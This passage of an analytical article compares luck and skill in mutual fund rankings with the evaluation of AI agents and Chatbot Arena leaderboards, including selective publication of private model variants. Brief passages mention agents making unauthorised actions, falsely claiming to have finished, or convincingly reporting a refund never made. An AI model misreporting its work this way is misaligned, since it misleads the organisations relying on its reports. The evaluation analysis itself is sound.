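The 2021 group did worse than chance and the 2023 group did much better than chance, and the same was true in the top quarter. Of the 173 large-cap funds in the top quarter in 2023, 29 per cent stayed there for the next two years; about 6 per cent would have done so by chance. None of the 164 funds in the top quarter in 2021 was still there after two years.

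The difference comes from a single year, 2023. Of the 334 funds in the 2021 group, 196 were still in the top half after 2022, but only 23 after 2023. Few dropped out after that, with 17 left after 2024 and 15 after 2025. The 2023 group began after that drop. The likely cause is that shares in the biggest technology companies fell sharply in 2022 and led the recovery in 2023, so funds that had gained by avoiding them fell behind. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S.* scorecard for mid-2026, the largest companies then stayed ahead of smaller ones until 2026. A fund that suited those conditions could do well three years running without making any new good decisions.

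The longer records also contain reversals that luck can't explain. Of the large-cap funds in the bottom quartile for the three years to 2022, 49 per cent were in the top quartile for the next three years. Only 6 per cent of the top-quartile funds stayed there. Random rankings would put at most about 25 per cent of each group in any quartile. The funds mostly kept their investment styles, but the styles that performed best changed.

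The same can happen with AI agents. If one kind of task dominates for a year, the agents that suit it will top every monthly ranking. Their twelve good months are then little better than one for predicting how they will do when the work changes.

Ganti and colleagues interpret the 4.5 per cent as evidence that outperformance is usually luck, but that is 15 funds where chance predicts 21. A gap of that size would be unremarkable even if the funds' results were independent. Of eight separate categories, four of share funds and four of bond funds, only large-cap funds fell below 6.25 per cent, and the scorecard's summary puts them in the headline. S&P has a financial interest in the result, because it earns money from its indices, and index funds compete with the active funds in the test. But S&P says its readers follow the large-cap comparison most closely, so the choice of headline need not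 have been tactical.

Some of the other figures look bleak only because they are given without a baseline. According to the summary, just 2 per cent of top-quarter small-cap funds stayed there over five years, but we would expect 0.4 per cent by chance. Among bond funds, 7 of 137 stayed in the top quarter throughout, when we would expect fewer than one by chance.

A second baseline, from Ganti and colleagues, is too strict. It assumes that if results are random, half of the funds in the top half over one five-year period will be in the top half again over the next. Only 40 per cent of top-half large-cap funds were, but this counts as failures the 10 per cent that closed or merged and the 15 per cent that changed style. Of those still in the category, 53 per cent were in the top half again.

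### What the best funds had in common

Carhart (1997), in *On Persistence in Mutual Fund Performance*, investigated why fund performance sometimes persists. The study covered 1,892 US share funds between 1962 and 1993, including those that had closed. Each January, Carhart sorted the funds into ten groups by their return in the previous year, then followed each group for twelve months. The best group had beaten the worst by 24 percentage points in the ranking year. The following year the gap was 8 points, a third of its earlier size but still too large and regular to be luck.

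Almost half of the remaining gap came from momentum, the tendency of shares that have risen over the past year to keep rising for a while. A fund that happens to hold many of last year's winning shares ranks near the top, and it tends to do well again if it simply keeps them. To measure this, Carhart compared each group of funds with a mix of passive portfolios that had similar exposure to the market as a whole, small companies, companies that are cheap relative to their accounting value, and momentum.

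The last three of these explained 4.6 of the 8 points. Differences in fees explained 0.7 and trading costs about 1.0. The rest came almost entirely from the worst tenth of funds, which did badly even after allowing for their high costs. The gap between the best tenth and the second-worst tenth was 5.4 points, and Carhart could explain all but 0.1 of that.

Carhart found that funds whose returns consistently followed the momentum pattern did no better after costs, so the top funds seem to have held the right shares by accident rather than through skill at riding momentum. More than 80 per cent of the top funds dropped out of the top tenth the next year, compared with 90 per cent if rankings were random, and most differences between the groups had disappeared after a year.

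Poor performance lasted longer than good performance. The worst tenth of funds charged an average of 1.92 per cent a year, and the best tenth charged 1.22 per cent. A high fee reduces returns every year. An agent may have a recurring handicap too, such as a tool that times out on large files. If so, its failures will predict its future performance better than its successes will, because the cause of the failures is still there.

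Persistence also depends on the period. Hendricks, Patel and Zeckhauser found in *Hot Hands in Mutual Funds* that good performance tended to continue between 1974 and 1988, most strongly for about a year. Carhart attributed most of this persistence to momentum. *Did Mutual Fund Return Persistence Persist?* repeated Carhart's analysis and got the same result for 1963 to 1993, but found no significant persistence between 1994 and 2018, so an investor who relied on the earlier pattern would have gained little in the later period.

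### A simulated industry with no skill

Fama and French (2010) point out in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* that when a test ranks funds by their returns over a year or so, the ranking is mostly noise. The test could find little persistence even if some managers were skilled, because luck largely determines which funds count as winners.

Fama and French therefore used each fund's whole history and asked how widely results would spread if nobody had any skill. Cochrane gives the reasoning in notes on their method: if average returns differ across funds by more than luck can account for, some of the difference must be real. The measure is alpha, calculated here against a passive portfolio with similar exposures. For 3,156 US funds between 1984 and 2006, Fama and French

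- estimated each fund's alpha and subtracted it from every monthly return, which left a fund with the same ups and downs but a true alpha of zero;
- drew 273 months at random, with repeats allowed, and used the same months for every fund, so that funds still rose and fell together;
- estimated all the alphas again from the reshuffled returns;
- repeated the draw 10,000 times.

They then compared the real funds with the simulated ones. The figures below are alphas divided by their standard errors, so that a short, erratic record doesn't look impressive merely because it is extreme:

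| Position among all funds | Simulated, no skill | Real, after fees | Real, before fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

After fees, the real funds did worse than the simulated ones at almost every rank, and only the top 1 or 2 per cent matched them. The comparison is demanding, because giving the simulated funds a true alpha of zero after fees assumes that every manager is good enough to earn back the costs. Before fees, the real results spread more widely at both ends than luck allows, so some managers add value and others destroy it.

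Fama and French estimate that funds' true alphas before fees have a standard deviation of about 1.25 percentage points a year, and their simulations give a range of 0.75 to 1.75 for that figure. At the 1.25 estimate, about one fund in six would beat its passive equivalent by more than 1.25 points a year before fees, and about one in 44 by more than 2.5.

Differences of this size would be almost invisible in annual rankings. A typical fund's monthly return differs from its benchmark by about 2.1 percentage points, which gives a one-year alpha a standard error of about 7 points. If true alphas vary by 1.25 points, 51 per cent of top-half funds would stay in the top half the next year, compared with 50 per cent if no manager had any skill. About 7.4 per cent would stay there for all of the next four years, compared with 6.25 per cent without skill. For the 334 large-cap funds in the S&P scorecard,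 that four-year gap is about four funds. Repeat rates should therefore be near chance whether or not Fama and French are right about skill.

Their own test has faced criticism too. Kosowski and colleagues used a similar method in 2006 and concluded that a substantial share of funds did outperform. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) ran both tests on simulated funds whose skill was known in advance. The 2006 test found winners far too often, even when every fund had an alpha of zero.

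The Fama–French test erred in the opposite direction. It included funds with as few as eight months of data, and because it drew months from the whole period, a fund with 23 months of returns might appear in a simulation with only 11. Very short samples produce extreme values by chance, which raise the level that real funds must beat, so the test can miss genuine skill. Harvey and Liu corrected for this and found evidence of outperformance that fell between the two earlier results.

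### How many winners were lucky

*False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2010) uses the false discovery rate to estimate how many apparently successful funds are actually good. The method starts with each fund's p-value for the hypothesis that its true alpha is zero, counting extreme results in either direction.

Among funds whose true alpha is zero, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Very good and very bad funds should have p-values close to 0, so nearly all funds with a p-value above 0.6 should have zero alpha. Suppose that 30 per cent of all funds are in that range. The range covers 40 per cent of the scale, so zero-alpha funds must make up about 30/0.4, or 75 per cent, of the total.

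At a 10 per cent significance level, 5 per cent of zero-alpha funds will look significantly good by luck, and another 5 per cent will look significantly bad. If 75 per cent of funds have zero alpha, lucky winners make up 3.75 per cent of all funds. In the paper's example, 5.6 per cent of all funds look significantly good, so about two thirds of these apparent winners are lucky, and only about 1.85 per cent of all funds are skilled.

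Barras and colleagues applied this to 2,076 US share funds between 1975 and 2006. They estimated that 75.4 per cent had zero alpha after fees, 24.0 per cent had negative alpha and 0.6 per cent had positive alpha. The positive share was too small to distinguish from zero. At a 20 per cent significance level, 170 funds looked like winners, but luck could account for all of them.

Skill was easier to find over shorter periods. When Barras and colleagues treated each five-year record as a separate fund, 2.4 per cent were skilled, and these were concentrated among the most extreme results. About half of the funds that passed the strictest threshold were skilled. A portfolio of such funds, chosen again each year to keep the share of lucky ones low, beat its benchmark by 1.45 percentage points a year between 1980 and 2006. A portfolio that allowed a much larger share of lucky funds beat its benchmark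 by only 0.39 points a year. A very strong record therefore helped predict later performance, but not for long. Fewer than 6 per cent of the funds in the strict portfolio still qualified three years later, and the advantage of this method shrank as skilled funds became rarer.

The estimate that three quarters of funds have zero alpha is less secure. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, argue that the method counts many funds as having zero alpha only because the evidence about them is weak. It assumes that good and bad funds nearly always have small p-values, but fund returns are so noisy that many have large ones. In their simulations, the method classified 65 per cent of funds with true alphas of plus or minus 2 per cent a year as having zero alpha. Adding more funds wouldn't help, because each fund's own record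 is too short.

They also point to a contradiction in the original results. If three quarters of funds have zero alpha after fees of about 1 per cent, at least three quarters must have positive alpha before fees, but the same method finds only about 10 per cent. In reply, *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance* (Barras, Scaillet and Wermers, 2020) added data up to 2018 and reduced the share of funds with a true alpha of 2 per cent that the method misses from 65 to 32 per cent. The method would still miss about a third of managers whose skill was worth a great deal to investors.

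Suppose an organisation copies this method to sort agents, tests each one on 50 tasks, and finds that most do not differ significantly from the average. Those agents may still be better or worse than average, by amounts too small to detect with 50 tasks.

### Skill that attracts too much money

Managers who stop winning may have been skilled rather than lucky, despite what the evidence so far suggests. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) shows that winners could stop winning even if managers' abilities differ a great deal and never change.

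In their model, investors don't know how good a manager is, so they learn from returns. When a fund does well, they send it more money. Larger funds are harder to run, because big trades move prices and good ideas run out. Investors keep adding money until they can expect no more from the fund, after costs, than from a passive alternative.

Suppose a manager of a very small fund can beat the market by 4 per cent a year, but loses one percentage point of that advantage for every $100 million under management. The annual fee is 1 per cent. At $100 million, investors beat the market by 2 per cent a year after the fee, so more people invest. At $300 million, the advantage is only 1 per cent, which the fee cancels out. The manager is as able as before and now collects $3 million a year, but investors only match the market, so this former winner would look average in a persistence test.

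In 2002, Berk and Green fitted an earlier version of the model to data on fund flows and survival. The results were consistent with 80 per cent of managers having enough skill to earn back their fees. The lack of persistence therefore fits two very different accounts of the industry.

Barras and colleagues found a pattern that fits Berk and Green's model. Among the fifth of funds that received the most new money, 18 per cent were skilled over the five years up to the inflow, and 2.4 per cent over the five years after it. But part of this fall is probably the winner's curse. Investors chose those funds for their high returns, so the group contains more lucky funds than a random sample would. The method allows only for the usual amount of luck, and would count some of the excess as skill. The funds with the largest withdrawals improved afterwards. In Lazear's model of promotions, an improvement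 among those passed over is evidence of luck, but here Berk and Green's mechanism predicts it too, because a fund should be easier to run with less money.

Fama and French think their results contradict the model, which predicts that investors in active funds break even after costs. In their data, the money in these funds earned about 0.8 to 1 percentage point a year less than passive benchmarks. They also object to the model's arithmetic. All investors together own the market, so if passive investors earn the market return, active investors as a group must earn it too, before costs. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, finds that the model mishandles changes in a fund's size caused by its own investment returns.

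These objections count against the claim that most managers earn back their fees, but much less against the underlying point. As long as growth reduces a fund's returns and investors chase performance, a good manager's advantage will shrink after people notice it. So when a manager stops outperforming, the earlier results may have been luck, but the decline doesn't prove it.

### Where the comparison with agents holds

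Differences in ability are probably easier to see in agents' track records than in fund managers'. Fama and French's funds had an average of 112 months of returns. With the usual noise, an alpha estimated over that period has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. If true alphas have a standard deviation of 1.25 points, they account for only about a fifth of the variation in recorded alphas. If agents' true success rates average 80 per cent with a standard deviation of 4 points, they account for a third of the variation in recorded success rates after 50 tasks and 80 per cent after 400. A busy agent may complete those extra tasks in a week, but a fund would need decades to make its record that much more reliable.

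Fund managers also compete with each other. One manager's gain from a trade is someone else's loss, and a manager's advantage disappears once others learn to copy it. An agent that processes invoices correctly takes nothing from other agents, and its method will work just as well if everyone uses it. A good agent's advantage would therefore probably not fade as quickly as a fund manager's does.

If 3,000 equally good funds differ only by luck, the best fund's track record will be about 3.5 standard errors too high, compared with 1.87 for the best of twenty equally good agents. In this respect, the top of a fund ranking is much less reliable than the top of an agent ranking. But researchers know how many funds there were, while a team that keeps trying new instructions for an agent soon loses count of its candidates.

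A fund keeps its track record when its manager leaves, but it loses the manager's ability. Barras and colleagues mention that many managers with good records left to run hedge funds, so some investors were choosing funds based on the results of someone who had gone. The same problem arises when a supplier replaces an agent's underlying model but the agent keeps its name. Unlike investors, who cannot test a departed manager against the new one, organisations can often keep the old version and run both on the same tasks to see whether the record still applies.

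Wider permissions are the closest counterpart to new money, and can hide ability in the same way. Suppose an organisation increases an agent's share of difficult tasks whenever its overall success rate is above 90 per cent, and stops when the rate falls to that level. One agent succeeds at 99 per cent of routine tasks and 80 per cent of difficult ones, so difficult tasks will end up as about 47 per cent of its work. Another succeeds at 95 and 70 per cent, and its share will end up at 20 per cent. Both agents then have an overall success rate of 90 per cent, although the first is better at both kinds of task and does a larger share of difficult ones. A manager who looked only at the overall rates would conclude that the first agent's early lead had been luck.

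New money makes a fund's existing investments less profitable, so investors can no longer observe the manager's earlier level of performance. AI agents don't necessarily have this problem, because harder tasks need not make an agent worse at easy ones, and copies of it can handle more volume without interfering with each other. An organisation that logs success by type of task can therefore still check the agent on its old work.

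### Agents that trade

Claims about AI agents that manage funds have run into problems familiar to fund researchers. Developers have often tested trading agents built on large language models over short periods and on a handful of well-known shares. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, retested such strategies over two decades and more than a hundred shares, and the advantages reported earlier shrank considerably. The agents were too cautious when markets rose, so they trailed a passive investment. When markets fell, they took too much risk and lost heavily.

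Short tests favour a trading agent in two ways. A developer can choose, even unintentionally, shares that are well known because they did well. A few months also usually cover only one kind of market, so an agent that happens to suit that market looks generally able, like the large-cap funds that started their run in 2023. Tests on past data can give the agent a further advantage, because its language model's training data may have included what happened next. This possible advantage makes the poor results over the longer period harder to excuse.

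Live contests remove the risk that the agent already has the answers, but their records are still too short to show skill. If a trading agent truly beat its benchmark by 2 percentage points a year, and its returns varied as much as a typical fund's, it would need about 53 years before its average lead reached two standard errors. An agent with a lead of 12 points a year would need about 18 months. If that agent's monthly returns were five times as variable, which is plausible for an agent that makes a few large bets, it would need more than 35 years. Winning a contest that lasts a few weeks is therefore weak evidence of skill.

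## How private testing and selective publication raise leaderboard scores

An organisation choosing an AI agent can check how its underlying model ranks on a public leaderboard. But the developer may have tested many versions in private and published only the best, much as fund companies incubate several funds and open one to the public. Researchers have studied this most closely on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a website that ranks language models by people's votes.

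### From votes to a score

A visitor to the site types a request, and two anonymous models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and then learns which models wrote the answers. Each comparison is called a battle.

A simple win rate would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model instead, which gives each AI model i a strength βᵢ and assumes that

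P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

Software finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely and converts them to a more readable scale. On the usual scale, which evaluma's *Ranking Models by Head-to-Head Dominance* also uses, a gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If the two models' scores are Rᵢ and Rⱼ, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

For example, suppose a model with 1,300 points meets one with 1,200. The exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is 0.56. The higher-rated model wins with probability 1/(1 + 0.56), or 64 per cent. A lead of 50 points gives 57 per cent, and a lead of 11 points gives just under 52 per cent.

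The formula can also rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of battles with other models connects them. This works only if the battles are a fair sample of what each model can do and the kind of request stays much the same.

### Twenty-seven variants before one release

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 developers. Arena had apparently removed private tests from the data it released, so they also collected 5,864 battles from the website between January and March 2025. In each battle they asked both models which developer had made them, which automatically excluded the battle from the scores. If an anonymous model consistently named the same developer, they attributed it to that developer. Models can misidentify their developer, so the counts are approximate.

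*The Leaderboard Illusion* found 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta variants were on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that process images. According to the paper's conference version, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, and it took second place.

The model in second place was also different from the one people could download. LMArena said that Meta's entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard and promised to tighten its rules. More votes on the customised model could have made its score more accurate, but that score would still not have measured the version most people were using.

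Many of the researchers who did the audit worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta and Google on the same leaderboard. They disclosed this and published the code names of the private models so that developers could correct any mistakes.

### The proof, the simulation and the live test

Singh and colleagues prove that submitting several variants and publishing the best raises the expected score. Suppose the measured scores of N variants are independent draws from the same distribution, and F(x) is the chance that one of them is at most x. The best score is at most x only if all N scores are, which has probability F(x)ᴺ. The average gain from publishing the best is therefore

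∫ (F(x) − F(x)ᴺ) dx.

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a higher power makes it smaller, so the gain is positive whenever the scores vary. Scores can vary because some variants are better or because some were luckier, and the proof holds in both cases. It shows that the best submission will outscore a typical one, but not how much of the difference is due to luck.

They also simulated a family of models with an average score of 1,200. The main text gives a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, but a summary box gives about 100 from just 10. These figures can't both be right, because more variants can't produce a smaller gain. The larger figure is probably left over from an earlier version. The Arena team's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* criticises a 100-point estimate that came from drawing scores from a bell curve, whereas the main text now describes simulated battles.

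In a live test, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

The margin of error for each of the identical copies was about 20 points. If these are 95 per cent intervals, the 17-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors of the difference, which chance could easily produce. LMArena rightly objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that overlapping intervals are no evidence of a different ranking. A developer could still gain several places by publishing whichever copy scored higher. The 38-point gap between the two larger variants is about 2.2 standard errors, so part of it was probably a real difference in how much voters liked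 them.

### Unequal sampling and quiet removals

Some developers' models appeared in far more battles than others'. Singh and colleagues found that a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's battles, compared with up to 17.9 per cent for one from Meta and 3.3 per cent for one from the smaller company Reka. More battles make a model's score more precise and give its developer more user requests to learn from.

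LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve the experience for visitors, and that many of these models come from large companies. It also disputed the finding that open models had received 8.8 per cent of the data, citing its own figure of 40.9 per cent. Much of this disagreement comes from different definitions of "open". Singh and colleagues attribute 8.9 per cent to fully open-source models and 29.7 per cent to models whose weights anyone can download but whose training data or code may not be public. Together these make 38.6 per cent, close to LMArena's figure.

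The audit also found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while Arena's published code listed only 47 as retired. This differs from the survivorship bias in fund databases because a retired model's old battles still affect the remaining models' scores. But those battles reflect the requests people made at the time, and the mix of requests has changed. Requests in Russian, for example, rose from 1 per cent of all requests in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024.

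Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 battles among four models, with requests gradually shifting from one type of task to another. One model was weak at the first type but much better at the second. When they removed it halfway through, before its rating could recover, the final ranking placed two models too low and two too high. A second simulation produced wrong rankings when too few battles connected different groups of models. These simulations show that removing models can distort a ranking, but they don't measure how much it distorted Arena's.

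### The Arena team's reply

LMArena's main argument is that luck in private testing raises scores very little. In its simulation of identical submissions, based on real Arena data, the best of 50 scored only about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes each, which adds less than two percentage points to the chance of winning a battle. The error shrinks towards zero as new visitors vote after the release.

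A rough calculation supports this estimate. If a model wins about half of its n battles, the standard error of its score is about 347/√n points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. The highest score among 50 equally good submissions is, on average, 2.25 standard errors above their true score, or 14 points. Ties reduce the random variation somewhat, so an estimate of 11 points is reasonable.

The team also denies favouring anyone. It says that any developer may submit as many variants as the site can handle, and that large companies submit more because they develop more. By its count, it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It also says its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But in the same reply, it promises that a future policy will "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants,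 so the earlier rules can't have been very clear about this.

The assumption of 3,000 votes is weaker. *Feedback on Figure 7* treats that number as a minimum, but LMArena's reply says that models tested before release had been appearing on the leaderboard after 2,000 votes. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires only 1,000, though it says the number is typically higher. The error would be about 13 points with 2,000 votes and about 19 with 1,000, instead of 11.

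How quickly the error disappears depends on what happens to the old votes. Suppose a model is released with 3,000 votes and a score that is 11 points too high. If Arena adds new votes to the old ones, the score is still 6.6 points too high after 2,000 new votes, and it takes about 30,000 new votes to reduce the error to one point. If Arena discards the old votes, the error disappears at once, but the score is less precise until enough new votes arrive. Arena can choose to discard old votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on 12 July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on several leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog gives no reason.

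The two sides therefore disagree less about the statistics than about when the score matters. LMArena is right that the error disappears in the long run, especially because it shows new and leading models more often. But people pay most attention to a leaderboard when a model comes out, and all of the model's votes may then come from the private test the developer used to select it. An organisation that adopts the model that week relies on the score when it is most inflated.

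### Luck, better variants and voters' tastes

LMArena simulated identical submissions, so its 11-point gain comes entirely from luck. The 50-point gain in *The Leaderboard Illusion* can also include real differences between variants. If testing 20 variants produces a gain of 50 points, their measured scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck would account for only about 6 per cent of that variance, so about 3 points of the winner's gain would come from luck and 47 from voters' real preference for it. Both figures could therefore be roughly right for the effects they describe.

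*Feedback on Figure 7* argues that the real part of the gain is not a problem, because one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model. This is a good argument from the perspective of the released model's users. If a developer tries 20 variants and releases the one that works best, users are better off and the score is nearly correct.

Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models in which family B was slightly better on average. Family A still ranked higher because its developer tested several variants and published the best, while B's developer submitted only one. The ranking showed which published model voters preferred, but it would have misled anyone who used it to judge which developer was ahead.

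A variant can also be better liked without being better at the work. To study this, Singh and colleagues trained a model three times with different amounts of Arena data in the training mix. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
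|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B more than doubled, while general knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. LMArena points out that another AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the result doesn't show that human votes would rise as much. ArenaHard's rankings closely match those from human voters, but the result is still indirect evidence of how people would vote.

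The team doesn't regard learning from voters as cheating. In a statement reported by The Decoder, it said it is "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit the preferences of millions of people. That is a sensible goal for a chatbot, since much of its purpose is to please users. But if a model scores high because it learned to please voters, more votes won't correct the score, because the voters really do prefer that model.

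### What Arena has changed

On 18 September 2025, Arena began labeling scores "preliminary" for any model it had tested anonymously, until enough new votes arrived after the model's release. It had first proposed doing this only when a developer tested more than 10 variants at once, and requiring 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers more models but no longer specifies how many new votes are required.

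Singh and colleagues had made five main recommendations. By 2026, Arena had adopted some of them:

| Recommendation | Arena's practice in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants permanently | Private results still go only to the developer |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Several allowed, with no stated number |
| Remove open and proprietary models at equal rates | No such rule |
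| Show models in battles according to how uncertain their scores are | Usually equal chances, with adjustments for new and leading models |
| List all removed models | Public list |

The list of removed models dates from June 2025, according to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which Arena has since replaced. In July 2025, Arena also started giving less weight to battles between models that appear often, so that unequal sampling would not bias the scores. This reweighting can't remove the luck from private testing, because it doesn't change how developers choose which variant to publish.

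The rules now also address the problem in the Llama 4 case. A developer that wants a score published before its model is available elsewhere must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.

Leaderboard readers still can't find out how many variants a developer tried. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 tests of unreleased models and more than 400 public ones. A later, undated version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows several private variants.

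### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, address cases where the number of private variants is unknown. They calculate how many a developer could have tested before luck became a plausible explanation for a given lead over a rival.

How much private testing raises the best score depends on how similar the variants are. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so 27 of them offer fewer chances of a lucky score than 27 unrelated models. In Yang and Chen's examples, 27 variants are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent attempts. Similarity probably matters less on Chatbot Arena because each variant gets different requests, opponents and voters, which makes the luck in their scores more independent.

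Yang and Chen applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed sets of questions. The top model led by 2.61 standard errors. If the scores of any two hidden variants had a correlation of at least 0.56, that lead would be convincing with up to 17 variants. The limit fell to 8 after they allowed for uncertainty in their other estimates. Nobody outside the company can observe the correlation, so readers can use the method to see what they would have to assume to find the lead convincing, but not to check whether the assumption is true.

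Hidden variants were a minor problem on that leaderboard. Yang and Chen examined 394 cases where one developer's model ranked just above another's, and in 391 of them the lead was too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one model. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, found similarly few clear winners on 14 benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. They estimated that the top scores were between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high. On 12 of the benchmarks, several models belonged in the leading group. Keeping the test questions secret wouldn't prevent this, because the luck comes from which questions happen to be on the test.

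Arena's top place can be just as uncertain. Huang, Shen and colleagues found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings* that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes was enough to change the leader. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes a case in which this meant two votes, both for much lower-ranked models that had beaten the leader. The result mostly means that two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied, so an organisation would have lost little by choosing either.

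### Sets of plausible winners

Since the top models are often nearly tied, a leaderboard could publish the set of models that might be best instead of naming a single winner. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tested this on simulated data based on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The top-ranked model was actually the best only 0 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Sets built to contain the best model at least 95 per cent of the time held between 8 and 35 models.

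The paper builds its sets with a method called multiple comparisons with the best, which works roughly as follows:

- Compare each pair of models on the same questions. Questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, which removes much of the luck.
- Draw a new set of questions at random from the old ones, with repeats allowed, and recalculate all the differences. Repeat this thousands of times.
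- From these repetitions, find how large a lead luck could produce when many rivals each have a chance to pull ahead.
- Remove a model from the set only if some rival beats it by more than that.

Suppose model A comes first on a 1,000-question test with 80 per cent, and model B scores 79 per cent. The two differ on 100 questions, of which A gets 55 right and B gets 45, so A's lead of one percentage point has a standard error of one point. Model C scores 77.5 per cent, about 2.3 standard errors behind A, and model D scores 74 per cent, about five behind. With around 30 rivals, luck could plausibly produce a lead of about three standard errors, so the method removes D but keeps B and C, although an ordinary test of A against C alone would have found a significant difference.

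A model can be in the set and still be much worse than the leader. A short test provides little evidence, so the set will be large and may include some poor models. But a top-ranked model that isn't the best may be only a fraction of a point worse than the one that is. The 0 to 58 per cent figure therefore measures how often the top-ranked model is not the best, not how much an organisation would lose by relying on the ranking.

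*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) applied a different method to Chatbot Arena votes and narrowed the set of possible first-place models to one, a version of GPT-4o. A leaderboard with many votes and a clear leader can therefore support a claim about first place.

An organisation may care more about whether a model is in the top ten than whether it is first. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes how to check this with Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. An analyst tests every model against every other, which takes 155,630 one-sided tests for 395 models. If 4 models are clearly better than a given model and 300 are clearly worse, its true rank is between 5th and 95th.

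### A leaderboard place in an agent's record

A high Arena ranking is some evidence that a model is good, and it can help an organisation decide which agents to try. Before using the ranking to justify giving an agent more autonomy, the organisation should check whether the score is still preliminary and whether the version it will run is the one people voted on. It could also ask the supplier how many variants it tested. Arena ranks models, but an agent's performance also depends on instructions, tools and permissions that Arena's voters never saw.

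A bigger problem is that a vote records which of two answers someone preferred, not whether either was correct. If one model beats another 64 per cent of the time, both might still complete 95 per cent of an organisation's tasks correctly, or both might complete 60 per cent. Voters may also be unable to tell whether an answer is right. The forum post *What is LMArena actually measuring?* suggests that persuasive answers may score higher. This is conjecture, but an agent that convincingly reports a refund it never made could easily win a vote.

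Preferences also vary with the request and the person. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Chughtai and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena battles in 116 languages and found that nearly two thirds of the votes that picked a winner cancelled each other out. An organisation whose agent handles German invoices may therefore learn little from an overall ranking.

Arena has begun to measure behaviour. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on real tasks using signals such as whether users download the files the model produces, express disapproval or have to try again. In October it added an index of failures, including unauthorised actions and false claims of having finished. These measures are much closer to what an organisation needs to know before it lets an agent work alone.

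The first versions of two of these signals also had selection problems. One measured how quickly a model recovered after a failed command, so it used only sessions where something went wrong, and a model that made no mistakes got no credit. The other measured whether a model corrected itself after a user complained, which gave models that made more mistakes more chances to score. Arena changed both signals in autumn 2026 to count work that went right the first time, and many models changed position in the command-line ranking.

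## Adjusting an observed success rate for selection

An organisation that has picked the best of several agents can adjust the winner's observed success rate before acting on it. The four kinds of correction in use need different information about the losing candidates and can give very different estimates for the same winner.

### Shrinking toward the group average

Shrinkage moves each agent's observed success rate toward the average of its group, and moves it further when the record is short. It uses the number of tasks and successes for every candidate, including those nobody chose.

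The calculation starts with a prior, which here describes how true success rates vary across the group. The beta distribution is a convenient choice because it covers rates between 0 and 1 and has only two parameters, a and b. Its height at a true rate p is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1−p)ᵇ⁻¹. Its mean is m = a/(a+b), and its variance is m(1−m)/(a+b+1).

Suppose that agents' true success rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b, a mean of 90 per cent and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The variance, 0.9 × 0.1/(a+b+1), must equal 0.03², so a+b is 99, a is 89.1 and b is 9.9.

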